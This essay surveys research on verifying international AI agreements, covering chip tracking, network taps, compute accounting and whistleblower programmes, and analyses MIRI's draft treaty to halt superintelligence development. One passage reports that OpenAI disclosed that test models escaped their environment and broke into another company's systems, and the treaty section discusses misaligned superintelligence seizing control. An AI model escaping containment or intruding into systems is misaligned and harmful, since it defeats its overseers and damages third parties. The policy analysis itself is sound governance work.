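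Inspectors would have to find the chips, work out what those chips are doing, and make sure they haven't missed any. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer-reviewed, describes six layers of verification, each meant to cover the whole task: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper deals only with work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

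### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and a developer can spread one training run over several sites. New AI chips, however, come from fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors could register the chips there, follow them to a declared data centre, check in person that a random sample is still in place, and monitor the rest with cameras.

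Chips already in use are harder to register because nobody has kept a central record of them and many have no known owner. Measuring signal delay, the method proposed for catching smugglers, would replace some visits, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's responses.

### Proof without disclosure

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how an operator could prove what its chips did without revealing its secrets. The operator first makes a cryptographic commitment. It runs a file, such as a set of training data, through a function that produces a short string of characters, then gives inspectors the string and keeps the file. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. If the operator later presents the file for checking,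 a computer recalculates the string, and a match shows that the file is the original.

The checking takes place in a neutral data centre that the two countries build and guard together. The operator brings its data and the inspectors bring their tests, but neither side can read what the other has brought, and only the verdict leaves the building. A thousand pass-or-fail verdicts contain at most 1,000 bits, far too few to carry the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which take up several trillion bits. In a similar design by Baker and colleagues, the inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the operator's guards control everything that leaves the building. The guards might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals.

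A commitment shows only that a file has not changed, so an operator could commit to harmless data and train on something else. To prevent this, equipment in the operator's own data centre has to record the work as it happens.

### What equipment can record

The chip itself can best record how it is used. Many AI chips already have a version of secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could record which program, data and weights the chip used, and sign the record with the chip's secret key. Another existing feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's.

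All this assumes that the chip works as claimed, even if a company from the inspected country designed it. Such security features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module from Intel. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of its own and AMD's processors. Chip companies rarely pay more than $100,000 for a report of even a critical flaw, and a state could easily offer more. Nobody can repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors can compare a chip with its published design by stripping it layer by layer under an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip, so they could check only a sample.

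A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers. Both countries can design it together and have it made in an older, simpler factory, so inspectors can use it without having to trust the AI chip. If a chip signs a false record, the copied traffic may not match it. But the fastest links between chips carry about a terabyte per second, as much as an ordinary hard drive holds, so a tap can store only random samples. Manufacturers also keep the design of these links secret, and tapping them would require redesigning some hardware. A tap between servers is easier to install but misses what happens inside each server. Nobody yet knows how to use samples of traffic to check reliably that a cluster ran only the declared program. A tap can also conflict with a chip's own security, because chips that use confidential computing encrypt the data they exchange, and inspectors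 would need the keys to read it.

Sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions are simpler, and operators can add them to existing chips. They show how hard a chip is working but give only a rough idea of what it is computing, and their readings are too noisy to reveal small violations. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed of the run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error that size could hide the work of 1,000 to 2,000 of them. Inspectors could correct for the effect of the weather, but a chip's energy use also depends on the type of calculation, how often it fetches data from memory and how worn it is.

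Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that requires no access to the operator's code. They would divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, whereas an answer of 1,000 words is about 6 kilobytes. A slow connection is therefore enough for answering questions but not for joining a large training run. The limit would become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication, and it would not stop anyone from running an existing dangerous model.

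Chips could also enforce the rules directly by shutting down unless their licence is regularly renewed. Hidden chips would then stop working too, unless someone could disable the licence check. But whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, each country could license its own chips while inspectors monitored which licences it issued, so that it could still break the agreement but not secretly.

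### Recomputing a sample of the work

The records from a chip, a tap or a sensor are more convincing if inspectors can repeat some of the work and get the same result. Suppose a developer saved 1,001 copies of a model during training, dividing the run into 1,000 stretches. Inspectors choose ten stretches at random. For each one, they load the copy saved at its start, the training program and the declared data into the neutral data centre and repeat the training up to the next saved copy. If the result matches that next copy, apart from small differences caused by the hardware, the declared data and program do lead from one copy to the next. Repeating the ten stretches takes about 1 percent of the computation used in the original run.

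A cheater can try to produce records that pass this test, for example by training two different models and presenting their records as a single run. Only the stretch where the two runs meet would fail, and inspectors who check ten of 1,000 stretches at random have a 1 percent chance of including it. They therefore need tests that take little compute and can be applied to every stretch, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights. They can require the operator to start from random weights and use the data in a random order, so that it can't arrange either to produce a chosen result. They can also test whether each saved model shows the strongest memorization of the data it was supposedly trained on last.

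Limited experiments support some of these tests, but people may find new ways to cheat. The training program could contain instructions to replace the weights with others hidden in the data, so inspectors have to examine the program too. Training data also can't be put in a random order when the model generates it during reinforcement learning. Frontier models increasingly rely on this method, so rules written for ordinary training would miss a growing part of their training.

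### Accounting for every hour

Even if all the declared work is real, the chips may also have done undeclared work. Compute accounting checks for this by comparing how long the chips ran with how long the declared work should have taken.

Suppose that a data centre ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares a training run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and 2 million chip-hours of answering customers' questions. At its peak speed an H100 can do about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, but much of the time it is waiting for data. If inspectors assume that it reached 40 percent of its peak speed, the training run took

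7.2 × 10²⁴ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) = 5 million chip-hours.

This and the customers' questions account for 7 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours. Running about 280 chips for a month would use the remaining 200,000.

The assumed efficiency has a large effect on this result. If the operator had secretly reached 50 percent of peak speed, the training run would have taken only 4 million chip-hours, leaving another million for forbidden work. Together with the 200,000 already unexplained, that would be enough to run almost 1,700 chips for the whole month. Inspectors can guard against this by assuming 50 percent, but then an honest operator that reached only 40 percent would appear to be hiding a million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such operators technical help to become more efficient.

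Power measurements provide a second estimate. Inspectors can use the chips' electricity consumption to calculate roughly how many operations they performed, and compare that with the number the declared work required. This comparison is difficult for training because chips often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, so they do more operations than the model needs. Inspectors can also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. A cheater could try to imitate that pattern with fewer chips, and nobody knows yet how hard that would be.

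### What 300 checks can show

Inspectors can't examine everything, but random samples are surprisingly powerful. If a country misuses a share f of its declared chips and inspectors check the work of n chips chosen at random, they find at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the country misuses 1 percent of its chips, 300 checks give

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The total number of chips hardly matters, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. But the danger depends on how many chips the country misuses, and not on what share of its chips they are. One percent of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, and one percent of a million is 10,000. To have the same chance of catching a country that misuses 1,000 of its million chips, inspectors need about 3,000 checks.

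The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which work the inspectors will check, and that a check always detects misuse. If it detects misuse only half the time, the chance of catching the country in 300 checks falls to 78 percent. Honest work can also fail a check. If the chance of this is 1 percent per check, 300 checks will produce three false alarms on average, so an agreement can't treat a single failed check as proof of cheating. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then repeat the check or examine the site more closely.

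### Chips that nobody declared

These probabilities apply only to declared chips, because inspectors draw their sample from those. If a country declares 100,000 chips and hides 20,000 in a tunnel, inspectors can check every declared chip and find nothing wrong. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

Inspectors can use supply records to detect missing chips. Suppose factories have delivered a million chips to a country since the agreement began, its declared data centres contain 930,000, and inspectors have seen 40,000 destroyed. The country then has to explain where the other 30,000 are. Nuclear inspectors draw up a similar balance for uranium, but AI inspectors would not know how many chips a country had at the start. For example, no American sales record shows where the chips smuggled into China ended up, so inspectors would have to rely largely on China to declare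 them.

A site with 30,000 H100s needs about 30 megawatts, so it would show up in an electricity company's accounts unless it had its own generators or was next to a factory that used much more power. Satellites could also spot it unless it was concealed. A state could avoid both kinds of detection by spreading its chips over many small sites. Training methods that need less communication between sites are making this easier. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but they wouldn't rely on it for smaller ones.

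Hiding a data centre from one detection method can expose it to another. A government that put its chips under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres, and an employee might reveal the project. Orders for transformers, cooling equipment and network switches also leave records with suppliers. If satellites, supply records and informants each had an independent 40 percent chance of revealing a site, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one of them would. But these methods are not fully independent. For example, a tunnel under a military base, staffed by soldiers who rarely leave, is hard to photograph or visit, and few outsiders would learn what is in it.

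### Insiders and spies

Whistleblowers can reveal any kind of cheating, including hidden sites and tampering with the inspectors' equipment. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini report lists 1,254. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is again about 95 percent. If only 20 people knew, it would be 18 percent. The assumed 1 percent is the weak point of this estimate, since the real figure was evidently much lower in the Soviet germ-weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people.

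To encourage more people to report violations, Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. All visits would last equally long, so that those who reported something would not stand out. Employees could look at the relevant parts of their employer's declaration and say whether they matched what they knew. The agreement could also offer employees rewards or asylum for reporting violations. These programmes need no new technology, but if AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

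Inspectors can also use interviews to expose people who don't want to reveal anything, because a group that lies has to agree on many details. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would ask only questions that both sides had approved. A government could still choose a few loyal employees and rehearse their answers. More reliable lie detectors would make that harder, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

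Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without the other country's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from such agencies. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could reliably and continuously track everything a rival's data centres compute, but it makes false declarations riskier. Its evidence is often secret, so it is hard to show to other countries. Most governments would have to trust American or Chinese agencies, which would give those two states considerable influence over who gets accused. Better security against the theft of model weights would also keep out the spies who check for violations.

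The people-based layers make the technical ones harder to defeat. A state that wanted to put a secret weakness into its chips would need engineers to design it and a factory to produce it. One expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company normally know about a change to an existing design, and that several have to approve it. Even a small, loyal team that never talked would still have to explain the traffic and electricity use of any declared chips it used.

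### What could start now

According to both the Oxford and MIRI reports, inspectors could start some tasks almost immediately, but others require hardware that still has to be developed.

| Method | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Almost none | Governments have to grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
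| Monitoring devices added to existing equipment | Several months to three years | Both sides have to trust millions of devices |
| New chips with secure reporting | At least two years, plus more than a year to replace most older chips | Both sides have to trust the chip's design |

Estimates of how long monitoring devices would take vary widely, mainly because they rest on different assumptions. Harack and colleagues think that focused work could produce and install simple devices, for example in network equipment, in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop, and another year to produce, a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that might destroy the AI chip if anyone tried to open it. According to the Oxford report, nobody knows how long it would take to install its network scheme everywhere. It is therefore plausible that a first device could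 be ready within several months, but optimistic to expect a whole country to be covered in that time.

In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their optimism depends on governments wanting such a system enough to pay for it and let inspectors in. MIRI is equally hopeful about what determined governments could do but stresses that most of the methods need years of research first. The agreement between these reports is not fully independent evidence, because Aaron Scher co-wrote both the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND reports.

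The MIRI estimates date from November 2024, so some of this work could have been finished by now if governments had begun it then. According to Baker and colleagues, one fund granted $4.1 million (about the price of 140 H100s) in 2024 for research on secure devices to monitor AI chips. Another funder announced $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for research on a wider range of hardware. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, still lists secure chips and trusted data centres as research targets. It also notes that companies now sell chips specialised for running models. These would probably be inefficient for large-scale training, but a determined state might still be able to use them for it.

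Tests so far have been small, including Tee and Happel's tests of chip fingerprinting. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing confidential-computing features to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that organisations that want to cooperate can already use the method, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would withstand a state that owned the building and the chips and wanted to cheat. Baker and colleagues want leading security experts, perhaps from intelligence agencies, to try to break these systems before governments rely on any of them.

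Even a finished system would become less effective as better algorithms and chips let smaller sites do dangerous work. Baker and colleagues therefore expect verification to prevent violations only for a limited time. They want it to cover the most advanced AI for long enough that governments can understand each new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production, though this would considerably harm ordinary users.

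### Weapons and small devices

Inspectors can return to a data centre and leave equipment there, because it stays in one place and needs a lot of electricity. A drone is harder to check because it moves around, runs on a small chip, and may carry different software an hour after an inspection. The signal from a device reporting on the chip's activity could also reveal the drone's location to an enemy. Few armed forces would accept that, and no army would let a rival study the software that selects its targets. Harack and colleagues judge that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons are hardly verifiable today and would be only partly verifiable after five years of effort.

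Most of the methods would also struggle to detect small devices. A model that runs on one chip uses too little power for sensors at a large site to detect, and so few people may know about it that none of them reveals it. Secure chips or taps might help if developers encrypted a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them, but only if nobody had already copied the weights. An agreement could limit the training of a weapon's model more easily than its use if the training needed a large data centre, but many military models don't need one for training.

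Data centres that do military work are an intermediate case. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would examine and seal a container, and the army could then move it to a secret location while monitoring continued inside. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors visiting a data centre do not see that equipment.

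### A request from inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI systems might soon improve too quickly for people to understand or control them. The letter says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the speed of AI progress deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research.

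The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wanted the option to slow down later but did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about how to use that option. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

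The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of being able to pace development. Supporting research into ways to slow development commits a company to much less than agreeing to use them, so these statements are weak evidence that either company would accept inspections. But the signatories know the technology well, and many of them would probably lose money if their companies slowed down.

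The letter does not mention verification, but no country could rely on a shared limit without it. The automated research that worries the signatories would be harder to verify than the size of a training run. An AI system that does research spends much of its time reading, writing code and running small experiments. This may look much like work for ordinary customers in a data centre's electricity use and network traffic, and it could continue under a strict limit on large training runs. Inspectors would have to know what the models were working on to tell the difference, and that is the information companies and governments least want to share.

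## A draft agreement to halt work towards superintelligence

Eight months before the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty with a full set of rules for halting AI progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems in the meantime.

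The paper argues that AI companies are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A superintelligence with other goals could take control away from humanity and might well cause human extinction. The paper argues that even a 10 percent risk of this would justify a halt, and cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. It acknowledges that the agreement would give up useful new AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and cost the industry a great deal of money. Somebody who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand will find these drawbacks far too great.

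### The fifteen articles

| Article | Purpose |
|---|---|
| I | Commits members not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it |
| II | Defines the terms and sets the numerical limits |
| III | Creates an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, and a technical body under it |
| IV | Limits the size of training runs |
| V | Brings AI chips into declared sites |
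| VI | Tracks new chips from the factory and controls their sale |
| VII | Lets inspectors check what the chips are doing |
| VIII | Restricts research that would make AI more capable or harder to monitor |
| IX | Sets up checks on that research |
| X | Pools intelligence, protects whistleblowers and allows inspections of suspected sites |
| XI | Gives members a quick procedure for disputes |
| XII | Allows sabotage and military force as a last resort |
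| XIII | Lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits are still low enough |
| XIV | Governs amendments, with a review conference every three years |
| XV | Makes the agreement permanent and sets conditions for leaving it |

Under Article IV, anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, must then approve the run in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, so that developers can't evade the ban by improving models they already have.

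Article V covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Large data centres would stay where they are, under their present owners, and admit inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. The treaty text allows 120 days to gather all these chips, but the accompanying timetable is slower. Clusters of more than 10,000 H100s would be monitored from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth, but finding the rest is expected to take two years.

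Members could still make and trade AI chips, but Article VI lets the Council cap yearly production so that nobody stockpiles chips for a breakout. The cap addresses a weakness of the joint pause in Gan's model, where growing compute makes cheating faster every year. Article VII relies on methods that inspectors have or hope to develop for checking how chips are used. Where those methods are not good enough, the owner has to switch the chips off.

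### Testing the thresholds

Scher and his co-authors would rather limit a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit the computation used to train it. They chose 10²⁴ floating-point operations because that was slightly below what models near the frontier needed in August 2025. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 existing models were already above the limit. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had set its threshold a hundred times higher, at 10²⁶. The draft agreement's limit is lower to leave a margin for better algorithms.

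The limit on unmonitored clusters has to fit the limit on training, or people could carry out forbidden runs on chips that nobody watches. Sixteen H100s that work on 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of their peak speed perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³

operations in a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. They would need five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50 percent of peak speed. On those assumptions the cluster performs 5 × 10²³ operations a year and reaches the limit in two years. Their figure is the better test, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full.

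Few developers would spend two years on one training run, so these two limits fit together fairly well. The lower threshold is weaker because the same 16 chips pass 10²² in about a week, so a small group could easily skip the approval process. It could also combine ten clusters to reach 10²⁴ in 73 days. The draft forbids linking small clusters for this purpose, but 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025 and draw about 11 kilowatts. Many companies could therefore afford ten sets, and few neighbours would notice them.

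These limits also become less effective as algorithms improve. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. If that continued after the agreement took effect, the limits would have to shrink at the same rate to hold AI at the same level.

| Years after signing | Operations once needed to match a 10²⁴ run | Training limit that holds ability constant | Cluster limit that holds ability constant |
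|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 of an H100 |

After five years, a permitted run could achieve what once took 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. To prevent that, the coalition would have to forbid runs smaller than those it originally left unmonitored, and inspect anything more powerful than a good gaming graphics card. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

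### Why the draft restricts research

A halt that lasts for decades therefore has to slow progress in algorithms as well as limit chips. Article VIII covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many scattered sites, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. The technical body would divide this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research, or help with it in another country. Research on particular uses, such as finding drugs or diagnosing illness, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

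Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that a halt cannot work without them. They worry about sudden gains as well as the steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would let 16 unmonitored H100s match a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a little over three months instead of two years, and it might come without warning. A very different approach to AI might need hardly any specialized chips.

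The restrictions would also have to be very effective. Suppose they slowed progress to a fifth of its usual speed, so that efficiency tripled every five years instead of every year. Efficiency would still improve 81-fold over twenty years, and the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to about 10²² to have the same effect. The coalition could lower its limits gradually because it would have years to prepare. The tests in Article XIII are meant to support this by showing how much a model of a given size can do.

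### The hardest part to verify

Research on algorithms would be harder to detect than a secret training run, which needs many chips, or a secret nuclear programme, which eventually needs uranium. A researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and try it on a small model. Since the agreement lets anyone train below 10²² FLOP, the experiment would look legal, and inspectors would have to understand its purpose to know that it was part of a banned project. Research for a permitted use can also produce a method that works for everything else.

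Inspectors would have to watch people instead. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the paper estimates that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching the few hundred critical staff would probably slow progress considerably, but it would not detect a good idea from someone unknown, such as a student.

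Inspectors might also find traces of banned research in the mid-sized training runs they approve, because the code would contain methods that were not on the list. This would catch someone who used a discovery openly, but a secret project would use its new methods only on its own chips.

The nuclear precedent offers the draft only limited support. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, discovered it. Courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Nuclear secrecy also protected knowledge that was useless without a large industrial plant, while the draft would restrict ideas in a field where thousands of papers are already public and usable by anyone with a computer.

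The draft agreement assumes that most researchers will obey the law because they want respectable, well-paid jobs. Legal bans, lost funding and social disapproval would then stop much of the work without inspections. This is plausible for companies and universities, which account for most of the progress today. It is less plausible for governments, which could exempt their own researchers from the law and pay them to keep quiet.

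AI systems might also take over the research. The authors judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on preventing the training of new ones. If that is no longer true, inspectors also have to check what people use existing models for, which they accept would be much more invasive.

### Why the authors think some countries can stay out

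If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues expect that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers in a third country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. The halt therefore has to cover every country, whether or not it signs the agreement. Scher and colleagues think the two superpowers could persuade almost all the others to join and could stop the rest from building anything dangerous.

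Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. China is now denied chips with no stated end date, but under the agreement it would have a right to buy them as long as it kept to the rules. The Council would have to approve each sale of chip-making machines, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

Non-members would normally get neither AI chips nor the machines to make them. The draft also requires permission to sell them other chips made with circuits of 28 nanometres or finer, which include the main processors in today's phones and laptops. Losing these would hurt a country with no AI industry far more than losing AI chips. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, though the authors suggest the coalition could end this too.

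The coalition's embargo could work only if Taiwan and the other suppliers of chips and chip-making machines took part. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty led by Beijing. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and the proposal includes a similar arrangement for chips. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and the makers of advanced memory all took part, a non-member would find it very hard to build a modern chip industry. It would keep the chips it already had, but these usually last only a few years.

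### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If a non-member, or a member that breaks the rules, continues working towards superintelligence, Article XII lists trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, or immediately in an emergency, any member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member needs credible evidence of such work, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. It may not use these actions to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

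This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with some improvements. The limits are numbers that everyone knows in advance. The attacker also has to publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, so the target knows that giving up the project will end the attack.

War remains a danger because a country that never signed has not promised to accept an attack without retaliating. If that country had nuclear weapons, carrying out the threat to attack might be more dangerous than the coalition would tolerate. The paper bases the right to strike first on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers would not count a training run as one.

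The definitions make force easier to justify than Article XII suggests. Under Article II, members must assume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. If a company in a non-member country trained an ordinary chatbot the size of DeepSeek's V3, it would be three times over the limit, and members would have to assume it was trying to build a superintelligence. The proportionality requirement ought to prevent an air strike in such a case, but the attacker judges proportionality for itself, and the Council reviews the decision only afterwards.

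Most treaties leave the use of force implicit. The draft agreement states it openly because its authors think a clear threat deters better, and because written conditions may prevent some abuse. That argument is reasonable if the members would really attack, but failing to carry out a written threat would damage the whole agreement.

### Hidden projects and a quick breakout

A member could sign the agreement and continue the work in secret. The authors are unsure whether anyone could find a hidden data centre with 1,000 H100s, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach the training limit in 12 days and perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Smuggled chips alone would be enough to equip one in China.

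They reply that a secret project needs people as well as chips. Governments would agree to a halt only if many people feared superintelligence, so some of the project's own staff would share that fear and report the project. Article X offers them asylum and protects their families. A hidden site of this size would also need much better algorithms, or many years, to produce a superintelligence, since many existing models took more than 10²⁴ operations and are not superintelligent. The limits on chips and on research therefore each partly make up for gaps in the other, but a state that evaded both would have no competition.

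A member could also break out openly. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ run in less than three hours and a 10²⁶ run in under 12 days. Inspectors would notice at once, especially if the owner expelled them. But the disputes procedure gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so the larger run could be half finished by the time the Council met. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories, a breakout might take ten years or more. The draft doesn't require this because it would deprive the world of the AI it already uses. Instead, it relies on monitoring and quick enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

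### Researchers who leave

If the agreement banned their work, AI researchers would have a reason to move to a country that had not signed it. David Luan, who headed an AGI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model, so a government would not need to recruit many.

The draft contains partial answers. The emigrants would find few chips in their new country, and the coalition could impose sanctions on that country if it helped them do banned research on a large scale. Former researchers would report where they worked, so the coalition might notice a group gathering in one place. The draft also mentions the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills abroad. A similar programme for a few thousand AI researchers would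 cost very little compared with what companies now spend on chips, although matching the researchers' present salaries would be expensive.

These measures work best against projects that need large amounts of compute. A dozen emigrants looking for a completely new approach to AI would need little equipment, and a country that wanted such a project could hide them. Stopping them from leaving would require exit controls on scientists, which democracies have rarely accepted in peacetime.

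### No agreed way out

The agreement has no end date and sets no conditions for ending the halt. Outside the treaty text, Scher and colleagues suggest some: a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods work, good controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Since the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could indefinitely block an end to the halt.

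The paper's answer is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short, and governments can shorten a long halt more easily than they can extend one that has run out. That is a good reason not to fix an end date, but it doesn't explain why members could not agree in advance on what evidence would show that alignment is solved. Without such a standard, a member that wants to resume work can say that it is solved, and one that is behind can always say that it isn't. According to the paper, leaders may one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

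A country can leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It must first hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and the other members may still attack it afterwards if it works towards superintelligence. North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty shows why these conditions are included. A small country would therefore gain nothing by leaving, but the United States or China could keep its chips and challenge the other to take them. To prevent that, the two countries could put switches in each other's data centres or keep important chips in third countries. The paper mentions these options, but the draft agreement does not include them.

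### Who would run the regime

The Council's two founding members would have far more power than the other members. Each can veto any decision of the technical body. Their inspectors approve or refuse medium-sized training runs in every member country, so a university in Brazil might need consent from both the United States and China to run an experiment. Both receive everything the inspectors learn, unfiltered. They alone decide whether to admit others to the Council, and they can amend the treaty without a vote by the other members.

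The United States and China would also be largely exempt from the agreement's enforcement. Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the Council, so if the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, China could refuse. Either country could also block a finding that it had broken the rules or used force without good reason. The Security Council's veto creates the same problem, which is why Baruch wanted to remove it for nuclear violations. The draft agreement addresses this by letting each superpower rely on its own intelligence agencies and act alone if necessary. A refusal would also be strong evidence of guilt. But smaller countries have no comparable means of checking on the United States or China, or of punishing them.

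Governments would gain power over their own citizens too. They would know where every large group of chips was, what it was being used for and where the best researchers worked. According to the paper, penalties may need to be severe, and members could consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. An authoritarian government could call a troublesome scientist's work banned research, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the charge was true.

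Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but think the alternative is worse. On the present course, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving one to ten people in control of it. If the superintelligence obeyed them, nobody could remove them from power. A halt would give societies time to decide who should control such a system. Scher and colleagues add that states already inspect nuclear plants, watch their citizens and keep some research secret, and that narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency would limit abuse.

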